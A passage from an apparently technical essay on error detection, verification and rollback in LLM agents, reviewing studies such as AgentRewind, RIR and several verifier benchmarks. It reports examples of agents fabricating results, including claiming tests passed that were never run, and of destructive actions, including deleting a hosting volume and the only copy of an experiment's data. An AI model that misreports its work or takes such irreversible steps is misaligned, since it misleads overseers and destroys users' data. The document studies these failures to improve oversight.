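The simplest design is to tell the model to check the environment. A developer can add an instruction such as "list pending bookings before you pay" without writing any code, and the model can apply it to situations the developer didn't foresee. But the model has to remember the instruction and recognize when it applies, and compaction might remove the instruction from a long transcript.

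A harness can instead run a check after every action. Anthropic's *Tools reference* describes two examples in the coding agent Claude Code. With a suitable plugin installed, a code analysis program reports type errors and warnings after each edit. When Claude Code moves a long-running command to the background, the result includes the folder the session is still in, because a folder change inside that command doesn't carry over. A similar message after every command would have shown the website-building agent that it was still in `/app`.

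Automatic checks run whether or not the model has flagged a possible problem, but they usually cover only general facts. A harness can report the current folder without having any information about which folder the task requires, so the model still has to detect a mismatch. A check after the action also comes too late if the action is irreversible.

The tool itself can prevent such actions by refusing to run when a precondition is false. Claude Code's Edit tool, which replaces one piece of text with another, makes the change only if the old text appears in the file exactly as the model wrote it. If that text appears more than once, the tool rejects the edit unless the model asks to replace every copy. Models up to Claude Opus 4.6 must also have read the file earlier in the conversation, but newer models can skip this in some cases.

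Before version 2.1.208, Claude Code refused to edit a file that had changed since the model read it. This version check protected changes made by other people or programs, but it also blocked an edit when the only change was to an unrelated line. Claude Code now allows the edit if the text to be replaced still matches exactly and unambiguously, and it notifies the model that the file contains other changes. *Fix stale edits (#42895)* added a check to the Zed code editor for files modified since the agent's last read.

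The newer rule causes fewer needless refusals but misses some conflicts. Suppose a model reads a file that sets `timeout = 30`, in seconds, and decides to double it. Meanwhile, a colleague changes another part of the file so that the program treats the number as milliseconds. The old text still matches, so the tool accepts `timeout = 60`. The notice about other changes may alert the model to the problem, but only after the edit.

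Refusals work without the model's cooperation, but only if every change goes through the tool. An agent that rewrites a file with a shell command bypasses the Edit tool's checks. Developers also have to build the precondition into each tool. If the flight app had required the agent to state the total it expected to pay, it would have refused a payment of $1,870 from an agent that expected $930. Similarly, a hosting service could require the agent to name the environment a volume belongs to before deleting the volume, which might have stopped the PocketOS deletion.

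### When a check pays for itself

Suppose a check costs *c*, the probability of an error that would otherwise go undetected is *q*, and detecting it prevents a loss of *L*. The check is worth making if

*c* < *q* × *L*

In the flight app, a user who cancels an unwanted $940 ticket gets 95% back and loses $47. Suppose that listing the bookings costs 2 cents and that one user in 20 has an old unpaid booking (both figures are invented). Without the check, the expected loss is 0.05 × $47 = $2.35, more than 100 times the cost of the check. Checking would save money on average even if only one user in 2,000 had an old unpaid booking. A user who never noticed the extra ticket would lose the full $940.

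These figures assume that the agent always recognizes an old booking. If it recognizes one only half the time, the check prevents half as much loss, and the right-hand side of the formula halves.

A separate check isn't worthwhile if the tool safely rejects actions it can't carry out. In the same run, the trading app rejected a sale of shares because the user hadn't entered a password. The agent requested the password and retried the sale. Checking beforehand whether the app needed a password would have taken about as much effort as the rejected call, which gave the agent the same information.

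The four criteria of Doyle and colleagues fit this formula. Uncertainty determines *q*, and the other three determine *L*. But an agent with a clean-slate bias will underestimate *q*. If it assumes there are no old bookings, it will conclude that looking for them isn't worthwhile. A developer can avoid this by estimating *q* from past runs or requiring a check before every payment or deletion.

The cost *c* also depends on whether the model or the harness runs the check. If the model does, it needs an additional call, and the harness resends the whole prompt with each call. In Li and colleagues' main tests, the tool descriptions alone took up about 30,000 tokens, so the model processed about 360,000 tokens of descriptions over the 12 passes in a typical task with 11 tool calls. Providers charge much less for repeated text, but it still adds time and expense. If the harness runs the check,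 it can include the result in a call that would have happened anyway, which adds only a few tokens.

### How checks fail

An agent may check the wrong fact. Before it booked the flight, Gemini 3 Flash looked up the saved passengers but not the pending bookings. An agent can also check every precondition of an action without checking whether its reason for choosing the action still holds. Fritz gives the example of an agent felling a tree whose doctor has told her to rest whenever she is tired. Her plan allows three chops before the first rest, but she is tired after two. She is still able to chop, so a check of the action's preconditions passes, although carrying on would break the doctor's rule. For a team of soccer robots, Fritz and his colleagues attached the planner's assumptions to the plan and made a new plan if one turned out to be false. In the tree example, "not tired" would be one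 of those assumptions.

A correct result can also go out of date before the agent acts on it. *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files* points out that an automatic formatter, the user or another agent may change a file in the seconds or minutes between reading it and editing it. A tool that checks just before it writes leaves much less time for such changes than a model that checks in one call and acts in the next. Some conditions must hold for a long time. Fritz reports that Musliner and colleagues proposed in 1991 that a robot should monitor a condition from the action that establishes it until the action that needs it. They noted that these checks may need planning too, since sensing takes time and has its own preconditions.

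The tool an agent uses to check the environment may be faulty. Before version 2.1.208, Claude Code's search tool responded to an invalid search pattern with "No files found", even if the files contained the text. An agent searching for remaining uses of a deleted function could have concluded that there were none. The current version returns an error instead.

Finally, the model may misread the result. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models on tasks that needed a single tool call. The models succeeded 98% of the time under normal conditions but only 46% when the researchers altered the tool's output, for example by adding conflicting values. When part of the evidence was missing, success fell to 14%. Some of those tasks may have been impossible, since a human judge could recover at least part of the answer in only 68% of a sample. The models also could not look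 again, which an agent in a longer task usually can.

Gemini 3 Flash misread an accurate result in the flight task. The list of saved passengers contained one name, Carl Lee, and the agent booked the ticket for him. The user was Bobby Shaw, a name the agent had already seen when it messaged the user earlier in the run. Looking up the passengers again would have returned the same list, so the agent needed to compare the list with the user's name in its transcript.

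## Verification by the agent or by a second model

Some errors, such as the flight booked for the wrong passenger, can be found only by comparing evidence the agent already has. A developer can ask the agent to make these comparisons or assign them to a verifier, usually a second language model that reads the agent's work and decides whether to accept it.

### Unused evidence in 95 failed runs

Wang, Wen and colleagues traced each of 95 failed multi-agent runs from its earliest error to its outcome and recorded how the agents handled any evidence of the error. Most of the runs come from two systems answering research questions, Magentic-One and CaptainAgent. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. In CaptainAgent, a manager assembles a team of agents and gives each an expert role.

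In 68 runs, evidence against the error appeared before the run failed. In 41 of these, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. Agents acted on it in only seven, and in the remaining run apparently no agent saw it. In 32 runs, the evidence was already in the trajectory when the error occurred.

The agent that made the error or its orchestrator flagged a problem in 17 runs, a tool or verifier did in nine, and another agent did in three, for a total of 29. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, and at least five of those runs had no explicit flag. Four responses removed part of the wrong state, and none removed all of it.

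The study covers only failed runs, which helps explain the lack of full repairs. An agent that had fully repaired its error would probably have completed the task, so its run would not be in the sample. The model provider's content filter also cut short 55% of the Magentic-One runs by blocking a request from the orchestrator, after which the harness printed a final answer that no agent had written.

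Still, the failed repairs share a pattern of replanning without correcting the underlying error. Magentic-One's orchestrator, which keeps a record of progress, often detected that a run was looping. It then made a new plan based on the same false belief, and the loop returned in a different form.

Suppose an agent wrongly believes that a certain website contains the answer. After three failed searches, a loop detector prompts it to try something else. If the agent still believes the answer is there, its best next action is to search with other keywords, and after that perhaps to read the site's archive page by page. Each time, the agent replaces the failed action but keeps the belief that led to it. It can leave the loop only by becoming less sure that the answer is on the site, as Bayes' rule would require after so many failed searches.

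### Which controls could have reached the errors

For each run, Wang, Wen and colleagues also judged which controls would have observed the error and been able to act on it. The last column counts the runs in which they considered each control the most direct.

| Control | How it works | Could have reached the error | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | A separate model reads evidence the worker didn't use | 74% | 11 runs |
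| Task contract | The harness fixes the goal, limits and required evidence before work starts | 67% | 17 runs |
| Rechecking beliefs | The agent compares a belief with the environment before acting on it | 43% | 17 runs |
| Stall rule | The harness interrupts a run that makes no progress | 40% | 14 runs |
| Recorded sources | The agent stores a fact only together with its source | 38% | 20 runs |
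| Tests | A program checks the result | 21% | 8 runs |

The 74% for an independent judge is almost the same finding as the 68 runs with contrary evidence, because a judge that reads everything could have seen the evidence wherever it existed. But the agents in 60 of those runs also had the evidence and didn't act on it, so 74% is closer to an upper limit on what a real judge would catch than to a forecast.

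Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would have carried it into the new attempt. In the other four, the error had spread to state shared between agents. Wang, Wen and colleagues list saved checkpoints as a control that could have addressed the error in only one run, presumably because saving a state does not reveal that it is wrong. An agent needs some kind of verification to know whether to go back and how far.

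The study has serious weaknesses. Claude annotated every run, and there is no figure for its agreement with human annotators. In 59% of the 88 runs that already had a human label for the decisive error, Claude marked the start of the error within one step of that label. Nobody reran the agents with any of the controls in place. Because every run in the sample failed, the study can't show how often a judge or stall rule would have interrupted a run that was going well.

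### Agents that check their own work

Researchers have measured some of these controls in practice, including the one that takes the fewest resources, having the agent check its own work. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1. They used language models to find the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution. They then replayed its commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official tests, so that they could compare the results with the agent's own verdict.

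The agents checked their solution in 99.5% of runs, but they detected only 61% of the wrong solutions and repaired only 49% of those they detected, so they fixed roughly 30% of all wrong solutions. The errors that checks reported were real 93% of the time, but when a check found no error, the solution was correct only 52% of the time.

That 52% depends partly on how often the agents were wrong to begin with. If an agent's first solution were right 80% of the time and its checks were as accurate as these, a clean check would be right about 90% of the time. Self-checking also seems to have helped. The share of correct solutions rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the end of the run, although some of this gain may have come from further work unrelated to the checks.

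Agents detect a fault much more often when the tool returns an explicit error. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports 1,920 trials in which researchers injected faults into the tools of six models. The agents treated 91% of explicit errors as a problem, but only 59% of wrong values that looked normal. They also reported a problem in 27% of trials where none existed, so some of the 59% were false alarms that happened to coincide with a real fault. Prompting the agents to check after each call did not close the gap between explicit errors and normal-looking wrong values.

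*When Tools Lie* (2026) reports more encouraging results from agents solving mathematics problems with corrupted tool results. Their accuracy recovered to 100% when the harness forced them to reflect, but stayed at 80% when checking was optional, because they often skipped it. The two experiments may differ because a model can redo a calculation without the tool, while an agent that gets a wrong price from a shop's database may have nothing to compare it with. However, asking models to verify the total in the running-sum task had mixed results, even though they could recalculate it.

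Current agents also overlook their earlier mistakes. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten coding agents on building software features in two to ten stages, each extending the agent's own code. Hidden tests scored every stage, but the agents never saw the results. In 95% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error, and its own tests rarely covered earlier stages. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, passed 84% of first stages but completed only 49% of the features.

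This is much worse than the 61% detection rate at the terminal, but the errors were probably harder to detect. Each had already passed whatever checks the agent ran before finishing the stage. The agent had also moved on to a new request, and nothing suggested that the old code needed attention.

### Are a model's own errors harder to detect?

In *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on ReflecTool-Bench, a set of 968 tool-use dialogues containing both user and assistant errors. The models had to diagnose errors in somebody else's dialogue in one task, and detect and repair their own in the other. They reliably identified users' errors but struggled with assistants' errors, and their performance dropped sharply when they had to handle their own.

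The drop could have causes other than models being biased in their own favour. Only the task with the model's own errors required a repair, which is harder than pointing out an error. A model can also miss an error for the same reason it made it. If it misunderstands how a tool works, it will tend to use the tool wrongly and then see nothing wrong with the result.

Feedback from the environment can make up for much of an agent's failure to notice its own mistakes. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,518 runs in software engineering, terminal work and science in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. When nothing was visibly broken, agents noticed their first mistake in only about one run in seven. Software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed errors their reasoning had missed.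 Terminal agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of their tasks, which Rahman and colleagues attribute to poorer feedback. The tasks also differed in difficulty, and the researchers describe the comparison as directional.

Training can improve self-checking, and models seem to learn more from examples that start with their own mistakes. In Luo and colleagues' method, a small model works until it has a complete solution, then a stronger model checks and repairs it. The small model trains only on the stronger model's part. This raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 46% to 63%, compared with 55% after training on runs done entirely by the stronger model. On tasks that all versions could solve, the three models trained this way wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as many tokens as before, but their total token costs were slightly to moderately lower because they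 needed fewer turns.

### Separate judges and false alarms

A separate judge doesn't share the agent's commitment to its plan, but it has to work out what happened from a long transcript. Rahman and colleagues asked six models whether finished runs contained a mistake and, if so, where the first one was. On software and terminal runs, no model found the exact step in more than a third of the failed runs, though GPT-5.5 came within three steps in about half. The exact step may be too strict a target, since even human annotators disagree about it, but a harness can't reliably return to the last good state without at least a rough location for the error.

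Recognizing that a run has failed is easier, but the judges also flagged many correct runs as failed. The table shows how often four of the judges flagged failed runs and correct runs. The rates for correct runs are calculated from the precision figures and run counts that Rahman and colleagues report.

| Judge | Software: failed runs flagged | Software: correct runs flagged | Terminal: failed runs flagged | Terminal: correct runs flagged |
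|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 98% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 48% | 97% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 34% | 93% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 92% | 51% |

This problem is hard to see in the usual summary score, F1, which combines the share of failures that a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are right. The best F1 scores were 70% for software runs and 88% for terminal runs. A judge that flagged every run would have scored 68% and 86%, because about half of the software runs and three quarters of the terminal runs had failed.

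False alarms become more common as agents improve. Suppose an agent fails 10 tasks in 100, and GPT-5.5 judges the runs with the same error rates it had on software. It would flag about eight of the ten failures and about 50 of the 90 successes, so only about one alarm in seven would be real. If each alarm stopped the agent or called a person, users would soon ignore the alarms. If each alarm made the agent revise its work, some revisions would damage correct solutions.

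Rahman and colleagues had more success with Scout, a small verifier (4 billion parameters) trained for the job. They trained it on 1,904 runs in which every step was labeled correct or incorrect. Its reward was the share of correct steps it left unflagged multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it flagged. A model that flags every step, or none, therefore gets no reward for its labels on a failed run.

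Scout was used to choose the best of several finished attempts at the same task. For the first two benchmarks, the baseline is Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on a single attempt.

| Benchmark | Attempts per task | Baseline | Scout's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5 | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 3 | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| BixBench (science) | 16 | 50.1% | 53.2% |

Only the first gain, on Terminal-Bench 2.0, is large, and it amounts to seven or eight more of the benchmark's 89 tasks solved. On SWE-bench, Gemini 3.5 Flash alone solved 76.8% with single attempts, so Scout's advantage over the best single agent was 1.2 points. General-purpose judges helped less. On Terminal-Bench, selection by Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 84.3%, and selection by Gemini 3 Flash gave 80.9%, slightly below the baseline.

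The verifier needs little compute, but it chooses among three to 16 runs of the agent, which need much more. Choosing among finished attempts also works only where each attempt has its own copy of the environment. In one run that passed its tests, an agent had freed disk space by deleting the only copy of a long experiment's data. On a real server, discarding that attempt would not have brought the data back. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a verifier could catch mistakes during a run, but they didn't test Scout this way.

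### How a verifier can confirm a fabrication

A verifier's skill matters less if it reads the wrong material. In 25 of the runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the original error was a fabrication, such as a lookup that the agent never performed. Suppose an agent reports that it ran 14 tests and all passed, when it ran none. A verifier that sees only this report can confirm that it is clear, consistent and relevant to the task, but those checks don't reveal that the tests were never run.

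A worker's report of success can be weak evidence that its result is right. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of a worker's results are right, and that it reports success for 95% of its right results and 90% of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, a success report raises the probability that the result is right from 70% to only 71%, and a verifier that has only the report can't improve on this by reasoning more carefully. If the verifier runs a test itself, and the test passes 95% of right results and 10% of wrong ones, a pass raises the probability to about 96%.

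A verifier therefore needs evidence that would look different if the worker were wrong, which usually means access to the environment or to raw tool results. The harness can give it read-only access to both. For the website-building agent, a verifier with this access could have listed the commits on `main` and found none.

A verifier can see evidence of a problem and still approve the result. In one of the failed runs, where the task was to find gyms within a certain distance, a verifier noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. A rule that rejects any fact without a recorded source would have been stricter than the verifier's judgement, which is why recorded sources are often the most direct control in the table above.

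A verifier also needs the original task statement. In ten of the CaptainAgent runs, the manager gave its team a garbled or different version of the question. A verifier that reads only the manager's version can approve a correct answer to the wrong question. Likewise, a verifier that took the location from the Gemini agent's report would have approved the shared directory in the agent's home folder, while one that read the task would have looked for `/srv/shared`.

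Adding a generic "verification step" achieves so little because different errors need different checks. Wang, Wen and colleagues found incorrect verification in 44 runs. The original errors in those runs were 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, six faulty handoffs between agents, four misread observations and two defective task descriptions. Depending on the run, the verifier would have had to check the source of a fact, the state of the environment or the wording of the task.

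### Reviewers with different blind spots

Even with good evidence, a verifier may miss the same errors as the worker or as another verifier. If *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the events that two verifiers miss an error, the probability that both miss it is

*P*(*M*₁) × *P*(*M*₂ | *M*₁)

Suppose the agent and a second model each miss 30% of the agent's errors. If their misses are independent, 9% of errors get past both. If the second model misses 80% of the errors that the agent misses, 24% get past both, which is only a small improvement on the 30% that the agent misses alone.

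*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared using the same model for a second review with using a different one. The reviews covered 30 samples of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 43% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 57%. The two models' findings overlapped by 41%, compared with 52% for separate sessions of the same model.

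The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer. The gain may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being good at reviewing rather than from it being a different model from Claude. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude. The experiment could also understate the value of a different model, because the errors were planted and Claude might be worse at detecting errors it makes naturally.

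Starting a new session with the same model has a smaller effect. In *Cross-Context Review*, an earlier report on the same material, Song found that a review in a fresh session had an F1 of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for a review in the session that produced the work. That difference could easily be chance. A repeated review in the original session did clearly worse, at 21.7%. Asking an agent to check its work again can therefore do harm, since the agent may report problems that don't exist once it has no real ones left to find.

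Models from different companies still share many errors. Song cites Kim and colleagues' analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and larger, more accurate models had more errors in common. As models improve, a second model's judgment may become more accurate but less independent of the first's.

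Different models will also agree on a false conclusion if they rely on the same false source. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite an experiment by Luca Zanolini in which models decided whether to approve payments. Every reliable way of deceiving the models relied on evidence they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best voting rule blocked 7.4%.

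## Replanning and rolling back after an error

After finding an error, an agent has to decide how much of its plan and completed work to keep. PLANEX kept the old plan if one of the plan's kernels held, and otherwise called STRIPS to plan new steps. Plan repair changes only the part of a plan that no longer works, while planning from scratch builds a new plan from the current state and the goal without using the old one.

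### Repairing a plan or making a new one

In the worst case, repairing a plan is as hard as making a new one, even though most of the plan already exists. *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* (Nebel and Koehler, 1995) proved this for a simplified form of STRIPS planning. Both problems are PSPACE-complete, which means they are among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

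For some easy kinds of planning problem, modifying an old plan can be harder than making a new one. A computer can find a new plan quickly, but no known method can quickly determine whether any plan would keep a given number of the old steps in their original order. This is true even if only one fact about the goal or the starting state has changed. The extra difficulty comes from trying to keep as much of the old plan as possible.

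In practice, repairing a plan is often faster than making a new one. Fritz describes a system by Kambhampati that repaired plans for stacking blocks 30% to 98% faster than it could make new ones, though Nebel and Koehler objected that the test problems all belonged to an easy class. Another system, by Gerevini and Serina, was up to 10,000 times faster on slightly altered transport problems. A third was faster than planning from scratch after small changes but slower after large ones.

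Speed is less of a reason for a language agent to keep old steps when it replans, because it can write a new plan in a single call. A better reason is that some of those steps may have already produced useful work. But an agent that keeps a step usually keeps the assumptions behind it too.

### Replanning and dead ends

A planner can ignore uncertainty and still do well if it replans after every unexpected outcome, as Yoon, Fern and Givan showed in *FF-Replan* (2007). Their program removes chance from problems where actions have several possible outcomes. The original version kept only the most likely outcome of each action. A later version treated every outcome as a separate action, as if the planner could choose the outcome. The program follows the resulting plan until it reaches a state the plan didn't predict, then plans again from there.

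FF-Replan won the first international competition for probabilistic planners in 2004, mostly against programs that took the probabilities into account. It didn't enter the 2006 competition, but Yoon and colleagues ran a later version on that competition's problems, and it beat the official winner in eight of nine categories.

FF-Replan works best when a failed action wastes only time. In one competition problem, a robot sometimes drops a block but can pick it up again. FF-Replan has more trouble with dead ends, states from which it can't reach the goal. When the 2004 competition included blocks that could explode, both versions of FF-Replan failed most of their trials, although the other planners did no better.

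In *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, Little and Thiebaux (2007) worked out when it matters that a planner ignores probabilities. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) summarizes their conditions. The agent must have more than one route to the goal, and its choices must affect which route it takes. It must also be able to lower its risk of a dead end by choosing between actions that could both still lead to the goal.

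In one example, a person is stuck on a roof after her ladder has fallen. If she calls for help, someone will certainly put the ladder back. If she climbs down without it, she has a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A planner that considers only the most likely outcome treats the climb as safe and chooses it because the plan is shorter. The climb succeeds only 60% of the time, whereas calling for help always works, and the planner can't recover from a fatal fall by replanning.

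A planner can take the probabilities into account by giving each outcome a cost of −ln *p*, where *p* is its probability. Climbing then has a cost of 0.51 and calling for help has a cost of 0, so the planner calls for help. However, this method considers only one chain of outcomes at a time. Suppose one action can succeed in two ways, each with a probability of 45%, and another in only one way, with a probability of 60%. The planner chooses the second action, although the first succeeds 90% of the time.

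The PocketOS agent had a choice like the one the person on the roof had. It took the shorter route and deleted the volume without checking it first. The competition's server gave FF-Replan the exact state after every action, an advantage that language agents lack.

Saved states can let an agent recover from some errors that would otherwise end the task. Suppose a person has a 60% chance of climbing down from a roof safely on each attempt. If she could return to the roof unharmed after every fall, she would need about 1.7 attempts on average (1/0.6) to climb down. Rollback can help a language agent in a similar way, provided that the saved copy includes everything the agent's action changed and the agent doesn't repeat the same mistake.

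### What each response changes

The website run, where the false belief arose at step 2 and the first error at step 23, shows how the possible responses differ. Suppose the agent still believes it is in the repository and the harness has saved the agent's context and files at every step.

| Response at step 23 | Context afterwards | Files afterwards | False belief about the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
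| Retry the command | All 23 steps | Unchanged | Survives |
| Make a new plan in the same context | All 23 steps | Unchanged | Survives unless the agent questions it |
| Restore only the context to step 1 | Step 1 | All pages still in `/app` | Disappears, but may form again |
| Restore context and files to step 10 | Steps 1 to 10 | Early pages still in `/app` | Survives |
| Restore both to step 10, with a lesson that names the mistake | Steps 1 to 10 and the lesson | Early pages still in `/app` | Corrected |
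| Restore both to step 1 | Step 1 | No pages | Disappears, but may form again |
| Restore both to step 1, with a lesson that names the mistake | Step 1 and the lesson | No pages | Disappears and is unlikely to return |

A new plan can even hide the error. The agent might decide that the repository is damaged and run `git init`, which would create a new repository in `/app`. It could then commit the pages without getting an error message, but to the wrong repository.

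The lesson has to identify the false belief. "The search at step 2 found nothing, and the shell stayed in `/app`" would correct that belief even if the rollback didn't go back far enough, while "Staging failed, so check the git settings" would not. In the multi-agent failures described earlier, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs.

Rollback isn't always the best response, even when it works. The pages may have been fine, and an agent that understood its mistake could have moved them into the repository instead of writing them again.

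### AgentRewind

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that restores an agent's context and files together. It saves both at every call to the model, using a separate git repository to record the files in the agent's workspace.

The agent decides when to go back and how far. One tool lists up to 80 earlier points, with a summary of what happened after each. A second tool takes the point the agent chooses and a note for it to read after the rollback, which might list the hypotheses it has ruled out. The system then removes everything after the chosen point from the context and restores the files. The agent sees the notes from all its previous rollbacks in a system message.

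Zhuang and colleagues tested this on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks they adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has 5 to 12 hidden criteria in a fixed order. When the agent submits its work, a program reports the first criterion the work fails. A run ends when the agent succeeds or when it fails the same criterion five times in a row.

| Response to a failed submission | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 |
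|---|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% | 78.7% |
| Start again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% | 70.8% |
| Continue, with a guard model that blocks unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% | Not tested |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% | 83.1% |

In one task, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a software library and generate a catalogue without altering six deliberately malformed test files. When it continued after errors without restarting or rolling back, it overwrote the files by running the catalogue generator in the wrong mode and couldn't recreate their exact contents. Restarting restored the files but discarded the library repairs, and all 26 restarts failed. With AgentRewind, the agent again ran the generator in the wrong mode, but it rolled back to just before the mistake and used the correct mode on the next attempt. It kept the repairs and met all ten criteria.

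The gain on Terminal-Bench is four more tasks solved out of 89. MettleBench probably favours rollback more, because its tasks involve many operations that are hard to undo, such as rewriting a repository's history. In both tests, the agent found out from an outside check that its work was wrong. An agent without such a check might never choose to roll back.

Zhuang and colleagues set no limit on steps, time or tokens, and don't report how much time or how many tokens rewinding added, so part of the gain may come from extra work. They also gave a fresh set of attempts to each of 50 runs that had ended in repeated failure. Agents that could only continue recovered in 8% of these runs, and agents that could rewind recovered in 30%. Extra attempts alone evidently don't explain the gain, but most of the runs still failed even with rollback.

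They also removed one part of the system at a time, using GPT-5.4 on MettleBench:

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Files and notes, but context not restored | 65.9% |
| No rollback at all | 62.2% |
| Context and files restored, but no notes | 51.2% |
| Context and notes, but files not restored | 43.9% |

Restoring the context without the files was much worse than having no rollback. The restored context describes the workspace at the earlier point, but the disk still contains later changes that are missing from the context. This resembles the kidnapped robot problem in robotics, where a robot is moved without any record of the move and its position estimate becomes wrong.

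Rollback without notes also did harm, perhaps because the model ran at temperature 0, which makes its output nearly deterministic. An agent that returns to the same context and files with no new information tends to repeat the same steps, and five identical failures end the run.

Even the full system doesn't restore everything. It leaves running processes alone, so if a harness keeps one shell open throughout, the shell's current folder may not match the restored context. It doesn't recreate an empty folder that the agent has deleted, and the only file permission it restores is the right to execute a file. These gaps could produce the same mismatch between context and environment on a smaller scale.

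### Rollback-Induced Reflection

An agent may not realize that it needs to go back, or may choose the wrong point. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) give these decisions to separate calls to the same language model. Their system, Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR), saves the environment and the agent's history before every action. The agent can request a rollback, but a reviewer decides whether to grant it. The reviewer also inspects the run at intervals of

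*L* = *L*_min + (1 − *ρ*)(*L*_max − *L*_min)

steps, where *ρ* is the reviewer's estimate of urgency, from 0 to 1. The standard limits are 4 and 8 steps, so an urgency of 0.75 leads to another review after 5 steps.

If the reviewer approves a rollback, a selector narrows the search to part of the run, then picks the latest saved point that is free of the condition that caused the failure. In the website run, that point would be just before step 2. The agent then continues with a structured memory of its objective, what it has learned about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved and why the last one failed. The memory leaves out the agent's current state, because a statement like "the agent is holding the key" may be false after a rollback.

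Yu and colleagues tested RIR on household tasks (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and general research questions (GAIA). Its average success rate was 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method, depending on the model. Another method beat it in only one of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, and that method could restart after a failed attempt with a new allowance of steps.

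The table shows how much rollback and lessons each contributed on ScienceWorld.

| Version | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct agent | 31.4% | 67.9% | 70.1% |
| Rollback without lessons for the agent | 35.4% | 69.4% | 74.2% |
| Lessons without rollback | 34.0% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Both (RIR) | 36.7% | 76.8% | 79.7% |

Neither part was harmful on its own here, unlike in the AgentRewind experiment. An agent in a simulated laboratory can often undo a mistake with ordinary actions, such as putting an object back, so it may have less need to restore the environment than an agent that has overwritten a file.

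The choice of restore point matters a great deal. With Qwen3.8-27B, always returning to the start scored 71.6% and choosing the restore point in a single step scored 72.0%, both worse than using lessons without rollback. An earlier method, GA-Rollback, averaged 47.7% across the three benchmarks with DeepSeek-V3, while an agent with no recovery method averaged 62.9%.

These results also show the limits of a theorem in the paper. Yu and colleagues prove that the best possible policy with access to every restore point does at least as well as the best policy with access to only some, because it can always make the same choices. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a real selector will choose well.

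RIR used about one rollback per ScienceWorld task with DeepSeek-V3. It also made about ten model calls, mostly for reviews, beyond the agent's 42 steps. That is a moderate number of extra calls, but they can be long because a reviewer has to read the run so far.

A rollback can succeed even if the diagnosis is wrong. In one ScienceWorld run, the agent found a battery in the workshop, went to the bedroom and tried to pick the battery up from there. The simulator returned an unrecognized-command error, and the agent recorded a syntax problem in its memory. RIR moved the agent back to the workshop for a different reason, and the same command then worked.

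In a failed ALFWorld run, an error persisted in both the environment and the memory. The agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop, but it first picked up a hand towel and could hold only one object. When it tried to take the cloth, the simulator returned "Nothing happens." The system wrongly attributed the failure to the sink and the objects, and recorded that the agent couldn't interact with the cloth. Its first two rollbacks returned to a point where the agent was already holding the towel. The fourth went back far enough, but the agent picked up the towel again. The memory still contained advice against taking the cloth, and after nine rollbacks the agent ran out of steps.

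The reviewer's instructions include the rule "Rollback cannot fix a belief." This is too strong, because restoring the context to an earlier point removes a belief that exists only in the transcript. But the rule holds for the belief about the cloth. RIR deliberately keeps its memory through every rollback, so the reviewer would have had to correct that memory.

Agents can also recover within the same attempt by better diagnosing what went wrong. *Within-Episode Failure Recovery in LLM Agents via Progress-Gated Dual-Process Routing* (Kadu and Krishnan, ICML 2026) describes one such method. A fast process refines the agent's approach every three steps. If five progress scores in a row are low, a slower process looks for the cause and proposes a fix. On 134 ALFWorld tasks, the method raised the success rate of Qwen-3-8B from 35.1% to 75.4% and that of GPT-5 from 46.3% to 88.1%.

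These gains are very large, but with Qwen-3-8B, a tree search using the same amount of computation came within 2.7 points of the new method. The starting scores were also low. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B solved 96.3% of ALFWorld tasks as a plain ReAct agent. The two groups used different set-ups, and Kadu and Krishnan gave their agents no worked examples, so much of the gain may come from compensating for a difficult set-up.

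### Actions that a rollback can't undo

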